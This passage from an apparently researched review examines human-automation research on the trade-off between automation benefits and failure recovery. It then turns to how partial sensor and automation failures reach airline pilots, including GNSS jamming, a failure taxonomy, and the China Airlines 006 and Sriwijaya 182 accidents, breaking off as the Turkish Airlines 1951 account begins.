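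Sarter and Schroeder's results give some independent support to the boundary, because wrong commands hurt pilots' performance more than wrong descriptions did. But their experiment tested what happens when pilots follow bad advice, and a pilot who follows a wrong command may still be able to fly by hand once the system is off.

Onnasch and colleagues advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. Some researchers had concluded from Endsley and Kiris that medium degrees of automation are best. Onnasch and colleagues doubted this simple rule because they found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks. The advice to keep people involved is plausible and agrees with the icing results. But because the meta-analysis used only ranks, it cannot show how steeply the drawbacks increase at the boundary or anywhere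 else.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most of the evidence came from students doing tasks they had learned for the experiments. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that it applied to professionals in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. They had reanalysed data collected in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, according to a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

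Eight crews used a computerized procedure system that guided them through the steps of a task. They used it at four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated, with a different version of the scenario each time.

Each scenario began with a routine test in which the pressure-relief valves were opened and closed for about half an hour, until one stuck open. The crew could stop the flow by shutting a block valve in the same line. The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, that made the pressure-relief system operate again. The crew had to shut the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which triggered the relief valves once more.

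Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased, with no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the stuck valve. The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would have poorer situation awareness and respond less well to the failure. An automated procedure may leave a crew more time to look at the rest of the plant.

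The slides also report an experiment from the same year in the French utility EDF's simulator. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures in normal conditions, and the degree of automation had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. But they worked alone rather than in crews, they didn't have to use the procedure system, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. The published statistics imply that there were only six participants.

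### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues, three of whom, including Wickens, had worked on the meta-analysis, raised five objections to the nuclear experiment. Their main objection was that a valve in the plant had failed, rather than the procedure system, which was a tool for dealing with plant faults. More help from a working tool may well improve the way people handle a fault, and this does not contradict the lumberjack effect. A proper test would have made the procedure system stop, suggest a wrong step or miss a critical fact about the valves.

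This objection is reasonable, but the fault did partly affect the procedure system. When the valve failed to close, the conditions for the next step weren't met, so the automation could not continue. The crew then had to deal with automation that had stopped because of a fault elsewhere, as pilots do when an autopilot disconnects after losing its airspeed data. Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. This stoppage doesn't qualify under the narrow definition that Wickens and colleagues prefer, but under a broader one it is a common and important kind of failure. The experiment did not test silent failures, in which the automation gives wrong output.

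Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. Operators also answered the questionnaire only at the end, when a crew that had been confused for several minutes might have worked everything out.

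Jamieson and Skraaning have defended the questionnaire as a practical way to avoid interrupting crews during an emergency. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had accepted a wide range of indirect measures, including errors people made when given wrong advice. Their complaint about uneven standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire measured what operators knew when the failure occurred. The improvement in situation awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

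The operators themselves, however, reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the automation as its degree increased. According to the slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, these effects were statistically clear. After allowing for differences between operators, the degree of automation accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings of out-of-the-loop performance and 41% of the variation in ratings of cooperation. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to results that contradicted their conclusion.

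Operators may have disliked the automation because it was new to them, and people can feel out of touch without performing any worse. But Skitka's students and the pilots with the false fire message showed that people can also perform badly without realizing it. The ratings are a reason to look for problems that the performance measures missed, but they don't prove that there were any.

The nuclear experiment also did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off, so a complete test has to show both whether more automation helped in normal conditions and whether it hurt performance after a failure. If the more automated versions gave crews no real help, the crews may have had little reason to rely on them. The experiment can therefore provide evidence against the claim that more automation generally makes failures harder to handle, but it cannot show that crews benefited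 from automation without handling failures worse.

A relief valve stuck open in all four scenarios, so crews may have expected this failure after the first. Some crews still shut the block valve late or never solved the problem, which suggests that the task stayed difficult. Each crew faced the conditions in random order, which prevents a consistent bias towards one degree of automation. But the first-failure problem remains, because only the first of each crew's four scenarios could be a real surprise.

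### Students, professionals and small samples

Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect. A comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. That is a very large effect by psychology's usual standards.

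Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) by adding comparable data from two more scenarios. They estimated that the enlarged analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no significant effect of the degree of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This makes a large harmful effect unlikely for licensed crews doing this kind of work, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

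Even a small decline in how well crews handle failures can matter a great deal, as the speedbrake example showed, but it is hard to detect. If each crew faced a single surprise failure, a researcher would need about 435 crews in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90% in the share of failures caught. Even a drop from 90% to 70% would require about 62 crews per condition. Experiments with licensed crews rarely approach these numbers, so a harmful effect could easily go unnoticed. A continuous measure, such as response time, requires fewer crews but is less directly related to whether they avoid an accident.

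The evidence on the other side is also limited, because only four experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning list these four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, and the table shows the tau for each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
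| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel working outside their speciality | −.82 | Not included | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Military personnel doing a futuristic task | 0 | Not included | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | 1 | Not included | Not included |

Only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment tested how professionals performed after losing the automation, and its tau was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis revealed little about complex work and should have included a warning to designers about this. Wickens and colleagues later accepted that the lack of studies with real operators was an obvious drawback.

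However, the zeros in the table are weak evidence that professionals are unaffected. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, and Cummings and Mitchell tested three at each level of automation. With so few participants, most real differences would not be statistically significant and would be recorded as zeros. Both experiments showed trends towards worse performance with more automation when the automation was unreliable or the work was demanding.

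Professionals might handle automation failures better or worse than students. They know the system behind the automation, work in crews and have trained for emergencies, all of which should help them take over. But they have also had years of working with reliable equipment in which to become dependent on it, whereas students in an experiment have had about an hour. In the complacency research, experience reduced missed failures without eliminating them, and in the icing experiment, pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none. The drop in performance seen in students is therefore unlikely to disappear completely in the cockpit, but its size there is unknown.

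Part of the disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect means. It could mean that a higher degree of automation makes poor performance after a failure more likely, and that training, displays and other tasks can raise or lower the risk. In that case, one experiment that doesn't find the effect is only weak evidence against it, but the claim gives designers little guidance until someone measures how much each of these conditions matters. It could also mean that every increase in automation worsens performance after a failure in every setting, but the meta-analysis already contains exceptions to that.

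Bayes factors could make null results more informative. An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence either way. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit each possibility. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect, for example, means that the data are ten times as likely if there is no effect as they are under the specified alternative. The factor depends on how large an effect the researcher expects under that alternative, so the two sides of this dispute would have to agree on that before looking at the data.

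Researchers resumed the debate in 2024, but mostly over the same nuclear data. No experiment since then appears to have tested licensed operators or airline pilots at several degrees of automation when the automation itself fails without warning. The closest evidence on pilots with a faulty sensor is still the 2001 icing experiment.

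## How do faulty instruments and partial failures reach the pilot?

Failures of an airliner's automation are usually partial, with one sensor, channel or function stopping or going wrong while the rest keeps working. According to an analysis for the FAA, pilots in normal flight operations regularly face failures, malfunctions and systems that don't work as expected. Many partial failures begin with a degraded instrument, meaning a sensor or display that is missing, frozen or biased, or that disagrees with its duplicates.

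### How one wrong reading spreads

Most sensor readings pass through computers before they reach the pilot. Air data computers turn the pressures from the pitot tubes and static ports into airspeed and altitude, then send the results to the displays, the autopilot, the autothrottle, the flight management system and the flight-control computers. A faulty sensor can therefore make a system several steps away behave strangely, even when that system has no fault of its own.

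*Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) traces one such failure on the Boeing 737 MAX. In two fatal accidents, an angle-of-attack sensor gave a falsely high reading. The aircraft's computers use that angle to correct the pressure measurements, so the captain's altitude reading dropped by more than 200 feet and the airspeed reading by 13 knots. The two pilots' airspeed readings now differed, which set off a warning from the system that adjusts the stiffness of the controls to the speed. The false angle reading also triggered a low-airspeed warning and the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Later it activated MCAS, an automatic function that trims the nose down when the aircraft seems close to stalling.

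The crew saw several faults and had no indication that all of them came from one sensor. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with the checklist for runaway trim. They had not foreseen that the same sensor would already have set off other alarms, each with its own procedure, and that pilots would have to divide their attention among them. According to SKYbrary, diagnostic systems offer limited help in such cases because they deal poorly with multiple failures.

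Van Paassen and colleagues think a single bad sensor is more likely to set off a string of alarms in older designs, and in newer ones that stay compatible with them, because the automatic functions in these aircraft work independently. More integrated aircraft compare several inputs, which makes such a string of alarms less likely, but pilots find it harder to understand what the integrated automation is doing.

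### Comparing and outvoting sensors

With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which one is wrong, so the cautious choice is to stop using both. Boeing's updated MCAS works this way. It activates only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each high reading. The original version could repeat its 8.5 seconds of nose-down trim for as long as the conditions lasted. The drawback of comparing sensors is that the aircraft loses the function whenever they disagree, even if one of them is right.

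With three sensors, a computer can use a majority vote to identify a faulty reading. Suppose the sensors give airspeeds of 250, 251 and 283 knots. The bad reading pulls the average up to 261, but the middle value is 251 and would stay there even if the bad sensor read 400. A computer that takes the middle value can exclude the outlier and continue with the other two sensors. If those two later disagree, there is no majority to show which is right, and functions that depend on airspeed may have to disconnect.

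A vote among three sensors gives the wrong answer when two of them show nearly the same wrong value. If ice blocks two pitot tubes in the same way, they might read 283 and 284 knots while the working one reads 250. The middle value is then 283, and the computer may discard the only correct reading. The pilot may also get a message that the working sensor has failed.

Engineers can easily underestimate the risk of multiple sensor failures if they treat the sensors as independent. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors will fail on the same flight about three times in 100 million. But if ice blocks all three on one flight in a million, ice causes about 33 times as many multiple failures as coincidence does. Adding a fourth sensor of the same design would do little to reduce the risk from ice.

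Comparisons also depend on thresholds. A tight limit makes the automation disconnect over harmless differences, while a loose one lets a slow drift continue for longer. Checks can also miss brief errors. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, a computer sent some data with the wrong label, and the resulting false angle-of-attack values were too brief for the validation checks to catch.

Another way to check a reading is to see whether it makes sense given everything else. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the angle-of-attack signal on the two 737 MAX flights. The signal indicated a stall from the start, yet the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Someone who knows how aircraft fly would conclude that the sensor had failed. MCAS checked only whether its programmed conditions were true. The pilots could not have made this comparison directly either, because their instruments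 didn't show the angle of attack.

### A blocked pitot tube

An airspeed indicator works from the difference between two pressures. The pitot tube measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure of the air the aircraft is flying into. Subtracting the static pressure leaves the extra part, q, and the instrument converts it to a speed:

V = 661.5 × √(5 × [(q / 1013.25 + 1)^(2/7) − 1])

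Here V is in knots and q in hectopascals. The constants are the speed of sound and the air pressure at sea level in a standard atmosphere.

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 250 knots at 5,000 feet when ice seals the tube, including its drain hole. The static pressure outside is 843 hectopascals and q is 105, so the tube traps a total pressure of 948. The static ports still work. If the pilot climbs 1,000 feet and keeps the true reading at 250 knots, the static pressure falls to 812, but the trapped pressure stays the same. The difference grows to 136, and the instrument shows 283 knots. (A simpler formula that ignores the compression of the air gives 286.)

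| Altitude (feet) | Trapped total pressure (hPa) | Static pressure (hPa) | Difference (hPa) | Speed shown (knots) | Correct speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 948 | 875 | 73 | 210 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 948 | 843 | 105 | 250 | 250 |
| 6,000 | 948 | 812 | 136 | 283 | 250 |
| 7,000 | 948 | 782 | 166 | 311 | 250 |

The airspeed indicator no longer responds to speed. Its reading rises and falls with altitude instead, which makes the normal way of controlling speed in a climb dangerous. With thrust fixed, a pilot who sees 283 knots instead of 250 raises the nose to slow down, and the autopilot does the same in any mode where pitch controls speed. The aircraft climbs more steeply, the reading rises further, and the pilot or autopilot raises the nose again, while the real speed falls towards a stall. If the autothrottle is controlling speed instead, it reduces power, which also lowers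 the real speed.

In a descent the error reverses. The reading drops, and lowering the nose to regain speed makes it drop further while the aircraft accelerates.

In level flight, the blocked instrument stays at 250 knots. Checking it every few seconds doesn't help, because the pilot sees the speed they want each time. The clues are that the reading doesn't change when the thrust does, or that the nose is higher than 250 knots should require. If the front of the tube is blocked but the drain hole stays open, the trapped pressure leaks away and the reading falls towards zero, which is much easier to notice.

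### Four patterns in the cockpit

What the pilot has to deal with depends less on the broken part than on what the automation does next.

| What the automation does | What the pilot sees | What the pilot must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects and hands over | An alarm, fault messages and perhaps conflicting speeds; some protections are gone | Hold a pitch and thrust known to be safe |
| Carries on with wrong data | Normal mode labels, and an aircraft gradually leaving its proper speed or path | Notice a contradiction and stop using the affected function |
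| Acts strongly on wrong data | Sudden or repeated movements of the nose or trim, often with false warnings | Counter the movement and cut off the function |
| Compensates for a growing problem | Steady flight, with more and more control input or thrust | Notice the effort and take over before the automation reaches its limit |

When the automation disconnects, the pilot knows at once that something has happened, but then has the difficult task of flying without a reliable airspeed reading and with less help than usual. Envelope protection that depends on airspeed may also be lost, so a control movement that the computers would have limited a minute earlier can now stall the aircraft. Pilots can maintain a safe speed without the airspeed indicator by using known pitch and thrust settings, which gives them time to find out which instruments still work.

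Automation that keeps running on wrong data does not alert the pilot to the fault. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 in 2009, the autothrottle cut the power as if for landing while the autopilot held the aircraft on its path. Each function can look normal on its own, and the pilot has to notice that together they are making the aircraft too slow. The remedy may then be simple, such as disconnecting the autothrottle and adding power.

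If the automation acts strongly, the pilot notices the movement but may not know which function is causing it. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, so switching off the autopilot, a natural first response, would not have stopped it. The pilot needs to know which switch to use and reach it while handling the control forces and false alarms.

When the automation compensates for a problem, as in Bainbridge's icing example, the flight looks steady until the automation can move the controls no further. On Aeroflot-Nord Flight 821, the automation hid an unusual control condition until it disengaged. Disconnection can therefore be hazardous, because the aircraft may roll or pitch as soon as the automation releases the controls. A pilot should take over early and hold the controls firmly.

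*Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a preliminary study for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, reports research that favours continuously showing pilots how hard the automation is working, instead of alerting them at a threshold. Suppose an autopilot can apply up to 20 degrees of control to hold the wings level, and ice forces it to use 2 degrees more each minute. An alert at 18 degrees comes after nine minutes and leaves the pilot one minute before the autopilot reaches its maximum. With a continuous display, a pilot who looks after four minutes sees the autopilot using 8 degrees and has six minutes left.

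Over-reliance matters most directly when automation carries on or compensates for a fault, because the pilot must notice the problem without an alert. In its review of failure-detection experiments, MITRE describes failures that people detected quickly because they produced large errors, and concludes that how conspicuous a failure is matters greatly. Good compensation keeps the errors small, so the pilot has little to notice. Over-reliance can also matter when the automation disconnects, but mostly because the pilot may already be out of practice or unsure what the aircraft was doing. If the automation takes a strong wrong action, even a pilot who distrusted it all along might lose control. An investigator who blames over-reliance in all four patterns would therefore be grouping quite different problems under one term.

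Pilots also have less practice with many partial failures than with dramatic emergencies. Wood describes a review of 230 incident reports that divided malfunctions into "emergency" and "abnormal". Crews had often rehearsed the emergencies in a simulator and could apply a well-developed procedure. Procedures for the abnormal malfunctions were less well defined, so crews had to work out a solution, which probably impaired communication and situation awareness. Taking over by hand doesn't always solve the problem. In some incidents Wood reviewed, crews disconnected the autopilot after an overspeed in turbulence and then strayed from their assigned altitude.

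### Jamming and spoofing

Interference with satellite navigation is now a common cause of degraded instruments. Jamming overwhelms the weak satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position or time. Jamming usually leaves an obvious gap in the data, but a spoofed receiver may keep supplying wrong data. Several receivers on one aircraft can pick up the same false signal and agree with each other, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

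Reported jamming rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing rose 193%, according to IATA figures cited in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Latvia recorded 26 cases of interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). It recorded 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than in the same period of 2025. Some of the longer-term rise may reflect better reporting.

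*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate from Benoit Figuet, who runs a tracking service, that interference affects about 900 flights a day. That is a little under 1% of flights, based on IATA's count of 38.7 million in 2025. Interference clusters around conflict zones in the Middle East and near the Baltic and Black Seas, so crews on those routes encounter it far more often.

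The effect on terrain warnings is especially serious because the warning system's forward-looking function compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the ground. A false position next to a mountain can trigger a command to pull up while the aircraft is flying safely, and one over flat ground could suppress a warning about a real mountain ahead. The radio altimeter still measures the height above the ground directly below, but that gives less notice of steeply rising terrain. The FAA warns in training slides that crews may be unable to identify a false signal or deselect it.

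Hunt reports that pilots sometimes switch off the terrain alerts to silence false alarms. They then lose the look-ahead protection until they switch it back on. Some effects of spoofing can persist after the aircraft leaves the affected area, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. A crew therefore needs to cross-check the aircraft's position before relying on the alerts again.

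Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, told Hunt that he feared pilots were coming to see such warnings as normal and might lose trust in critical safety systems. The FAA's guide lists pilots' mistrust of flight-deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. Mistrust is the opposite of over-reliance, but the same event can cause both. A pilot might follow a map that has shifted by several miles and, later in the flight, ignore a genuine terrain warning.

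Ignoring a terrain warning that the crew can't quickly rule out isn't sensible, even when false alarms are very common. Suppose a route produces 10,000 false warnings for every real one. Pulling up each time is still the better policy if ignoring a real warning does more than 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary climb. A crash into a mountain could easily do that much harm. But a pilot who has heard only false warnings has no experience of that harm, and learns from each one that warnings can be ignored.

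Latvian authorities say that interference does not threaten flight safety there because aircraft have several navigation systems. That is reasonable for navigation, but on many aircraft the forward-looking terrain warning has no equally good substitute for satellite position. It can be hard to establish how much interference contributed to an accident. On 14 May 2026, a King Air C90 crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, in a fatal accident. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) says that a military jamming exercise had knocked out the aircraft's GPS. The investigators' preliminary report, as quoted by the training company FlightSafety, confirms that jamming was under way in the area but does not establish how far it contributed to the crash.

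### What counts as an automation failure?

In the 737 MAX accidents, MCAS worked as programmed. Whether that counts as an automation failure matters for research, because an experiment can only support conclusions about the kinds of failure it includes. Wickens and colleagues rejected the nuclear experiment as a test of the lumberjack effect because the failure was in a valve, not in the automated procedure system.

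Skraaning and Jamieson, who ran that experiment, responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that automation failure should not be limited to breakdowns of the automation itself, and used three aviation events to show what that definition leaves out. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* summarises these as cases in which the automation worked as designed but received inaccurate data from another part that had failed. Skraaning and Jamieson also thought it too broad to count every misconception about automation as a failure, because almost any bad outcome would then qualify and researchers could not agree on what they were testing.

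They proposed three categories of failure caused by automation and kept a fourth, for human and organisational problems, separate.

| Category | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | An automatic function stops or malfunctions | Loss of power; faulty hardware |
| Systemic automation failure | Equipment, logic or functions work badly together | Bad sensor data; use outside the design conditions; automation that hides a fault |
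| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design leaves the operator misled or without proper control | Hidden modes; failures nobody can recognise; badly divided authority |
| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People operate or understand the automation wrongly | Switching it off by accident; inadequate training |

A disconnection is usually closest to an elementary failure, while the other three cockpit patterns are mostly systemic. But one event can fit two categories. In their later reply to critics, Skraaning and Jamieson list Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 under both automation working outside its design conditions and unexpected or hidden modes.

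Some evidence suggests that experiments cover too few kinds of failure. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on automated driving and matched 93 failure events to the taxonomy. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, 82 of the studies involved interaction breakdowns, and only two used systemic failures. These counts support the complaint about limited variety but contradict Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that researchers almost always test a sudden, unexplained loss of function. Loft, a psychologist, added that participants usually see a fixed number of failures at random. These participants can learn only how often a system fails, whereas pilots can often learn when it is likely to perform poorly, such as in ice or near a conflict zone.

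Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that human-factors specialists should focus on what automation conveys to the crew, both when it fails and when it works as designed. The interface should show the automation's state and targets, what limits its ability to reach them, whether it is nearing a boundary, whether its data are valid, whether the result is operationally reasonable, and how to intervene. A warning about an approaching boundary would help when automation is compensating, as would clear instructions for intervening when it acts strongly.

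Mumaw's approach is limited when sensors agree on a wrong value, because a display can mark data as invalid only if some part of the aircraft has detected the error. His check for operationally reasonable values might catch a blocked pitot tube, for example by comparing airspeed with pitch and thrust, but engineers must first know which failures to design it for. In reply, Skraaning and Jamieson similarly argued that it is better to understand recurring failures before designing ways to prevent their effects.

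According to Skraaning and Jamieson, Endsley had three main criticisms of their taxonomy: it doesn't separate causes from effects, its placement of human slips puts the blame on operators for problems that design or management may have created, and nobody has shown that people respond differently to failures in different categories. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a classification need not be a causal model, and that they had attributed most of the slips to factors such as poor usability, training and workload. They accepted that evidence about responses was lacking.

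This last criticism matters most to anyone who wants to use the taxonomy in training or design, because sorting failures has little practical value if pilots respond to them all in the same way. An experiment that Cooke describes gives one reason to expect their responses to differ. Teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. When part of the display stopped giving location information, participants worked around it by sharing what they knew. When an apparently autonomous teammate, secretly played by a person, made comprehension errors, participants kept repeating their requests or gave up on the target. Some assumed they were at fault. But the experiment compared a display failure with a supposed teammate's errors, and did not test Skraaning and Jamieson's categories against each other.

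Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that safety research needs such a classification, though she thought it could help people who test systems look for hazards. She also worried about how it would affect blame, because "automation failure" directs investigators to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, while neither directs them to the company or regulator that tolerated a known weakness. She suggested labels that can overlap, so that inadequate training could also count as a sign of poor interaction design. Overlapping labels would suit cases like Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 better than separate categories.

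Skraaning and Jamieson report that none of the 15 published commentaries defended the narrow range of failures in existing experiments. They were already running simulator studies of how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. Before testing any remedies, they wanted to find out whether these failures cause the operators difficulty.

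## What happened in the accidents?

Accident investigations give the most detailed accounts of how airline crews respond to partial failures. Flight recorders store control positions, instrument readings and cockpit sound, so investigators can often establish to the second what the aircraft and the pilots did. But they can't determine where a pilot was looking or what the pilot expected to see.

Over-reliance, meaning that the crew leaves a job to a function that can no longer do it, is easy to find after a crash but explains little by itself. It explains more if the crew also had a usable cue that the function had failed and enough time to act on it. The six accidents reconstructed here differ widely on both points, and together they include all four patterns of partial failure.

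### China Airlines 006: the autopilot runs out of control

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. Less than four minutes later the aircraft rolled over and dived more than 30,000 feet.

The NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a minor engine fault in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). Turbulence had made the speed fluctuate, and the automatic thrust system reduced power on all four engines and then increased it again. Three engines responded. The fourth stayed at low power because wear in its fuel control limited its fuel and because it was probably also supplying most of the cabin's compressed air. It flamed out about 90 seconds later.

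When an outer engine fails, the thrust on the other side swings the nose towards the dead engine, and the aircraft starts to roll the same way. A pilot corrects this mainly with the rudder. The 747's autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel left. This made the aircraft fly slightly sideways and added drag. As the speed fell, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further, but its limit was about 23 degrees.

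| Pacific time | Control wheel | Bank | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Level | Power rises on three engines but not on the fourth |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | The flight engineer is working on the engine |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left | The engine has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | About 3° left | The autopilot has no more roll control to add |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
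| 10:14:30 | At the limit | 20° right | The captain releases the autopilot from holding altitude |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

For most of this time the instruments looked almost normal. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in the first three minutes, and the bank stayed within about 3 degrees. The turning control wheel showed how much the autopilot was correcting, but the captain's hands were not on it, and pilots don't normally include it in their scan. The captain concentrated on the falling airspeed, which was the obvious sign of trouble.

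With three engines, the aircraft's long-range cruising altitude was 37,000 feet, so it could not stay at 41,000 feet without losing speed. The first officer warned the captain about the speed and asked air traffic control for a lower altitude, without mentioning the engine. Meanwhile, the captain told the flight engineer to restart the engine, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet.

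At 10:14:30 the captain started lowering the nose through the autopilot. The speed kept falling, so 20 seconds later he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft was banked 64 degrees, and within a few seconds the control wheel had returned to centre, which removed the remaining correction against the roll. The aircraft entered cloud. The attitude indicators, which show pitch and bank, rotated so far that the pilots thought the instruments had failed. The NTSB concluded that the instruments were working and that the pilots had become disoriented. The aircraft lost about 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, and forces of up to about five times gravity tore off parts of the tail. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

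The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, though it had called this "causal" in its analysis.

The finding of over-reliance is well supported here because the investigators could judge the captain against a written standard. Boeing instructed pilots in its training manual to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disengage the autopilot while holding the controls firmly. The captain had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training. He used no rudder in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds between the loss of power and the disconnection of the autopilot.

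Distraction is also part of the explanation. The attitude indicator was right beside the airspeed indicator, and a captain flying by hand could also have fixed his attention on the speed. But he would have felt the increasing force he needed to keep the wings level, a cue he lost by leaving the autopilot on.

The NTSB's reasons for ruling out fatigue are less convincing. It was 02:14 in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime. The investigators pointed out that he had rested for five hours during the flight and slept for two of them, and was alert to the developing situation. He was alert to the engine and the airspeed, but a tired person can follow one problem closely and miss another.

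### Sriwijaya Air 182: two thrust levers move apart

A similar failure destroyed a Boeing 737-500 on 9 January 2021, less than five minutes after it took off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. The crew had less than 11,000 feet in which to recover, compared with more than 40,000 feet for the captain of the 747.

The autothrottle needed to reduce power during the climb, but the right thrust lever did not move back, according to FlightGlobal. The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, attributed this to friction or binding in the lever's mechanism. The autothrottle compensated for the excess power on the right by pulling the left lever back further. With more thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll left, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to resist it.

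The aircraft had a monitor that compared the positions of the spoilers to detect uneven thrust, and was supposed to disconnect the autothrottle if it found any. A wrong signal for the spoiler position kept the monitor from acting in time.

The levers started to separate as the aircraft climbed through about 8,000 feet. The crew asked to turn right to avoid weather, and the controller first limited their climb and then cleared them to 13,000 feet. When they acknowledged this clearance, about 75 seconds after the levers began to separate, the aircraft was turning left instead of right. A few seconds later, the autopilot disconnected with the aircraft banked more than 45 degrees to the left. KNKT's *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022) puts the start of the descent near 10,700 feet and the impact 23 seconds later.

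The crew had more cues than the captain of the 747 had. The levers were visibly apart, the engine instruments showed different power on each side, the wheel was turned to the right, and the aircraft was turning away from the heading they had selected. But they would still have had to look at one of these cues during a busy minute of radio calls and weather avoidance.

KNKT thought the pilot might have seen the wheel deflected to the right, assumed that the aircraft was rolling too far right, and turned the wheel left, which would have steepened the bank. The attitude indicator showed the true direction of the roll, and KNKT concluded that the pilots had not paid enough attention to their primary flight instruments.

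KNKT also said that complacency about the automation and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations, might have reduced the crew's active monitoring. It was right to be tentative, because there is little evidence about the crew's state of mind. The captain's voice was missing from the recording, which made it hard to analyse what was happening in the cockpit, according to Reuters' *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*. The investigators could tell that nobody corrected the levers, but not whether the pilots trusted the autothrottle, were busy with something else, or saw the difference and misread it.

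AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* (2022) states the conclusion more firmly, presenting the accident as part of a worrying series in which pilots relied too much on automation. The maintenance history complicates that account. Mechanics had logged 65 unresolved problems with this aircraft's autothrottle since 2013, according to AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022). An autothrottle with that record deserved close watching, but the airline had kept returning it to service, which suggested to each crew that they could use it normally.

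The Sriwijaya crew over-relied on automation in the sense that they left thrust and roll to systems that were no longer controlling them properly, but the evidence doesn't establish why they did so.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: idle thrust at the wrong height

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying the plane on his 17th training flight with passengers. The captain was his instructor, and a third pilot was observing from the cockpit.

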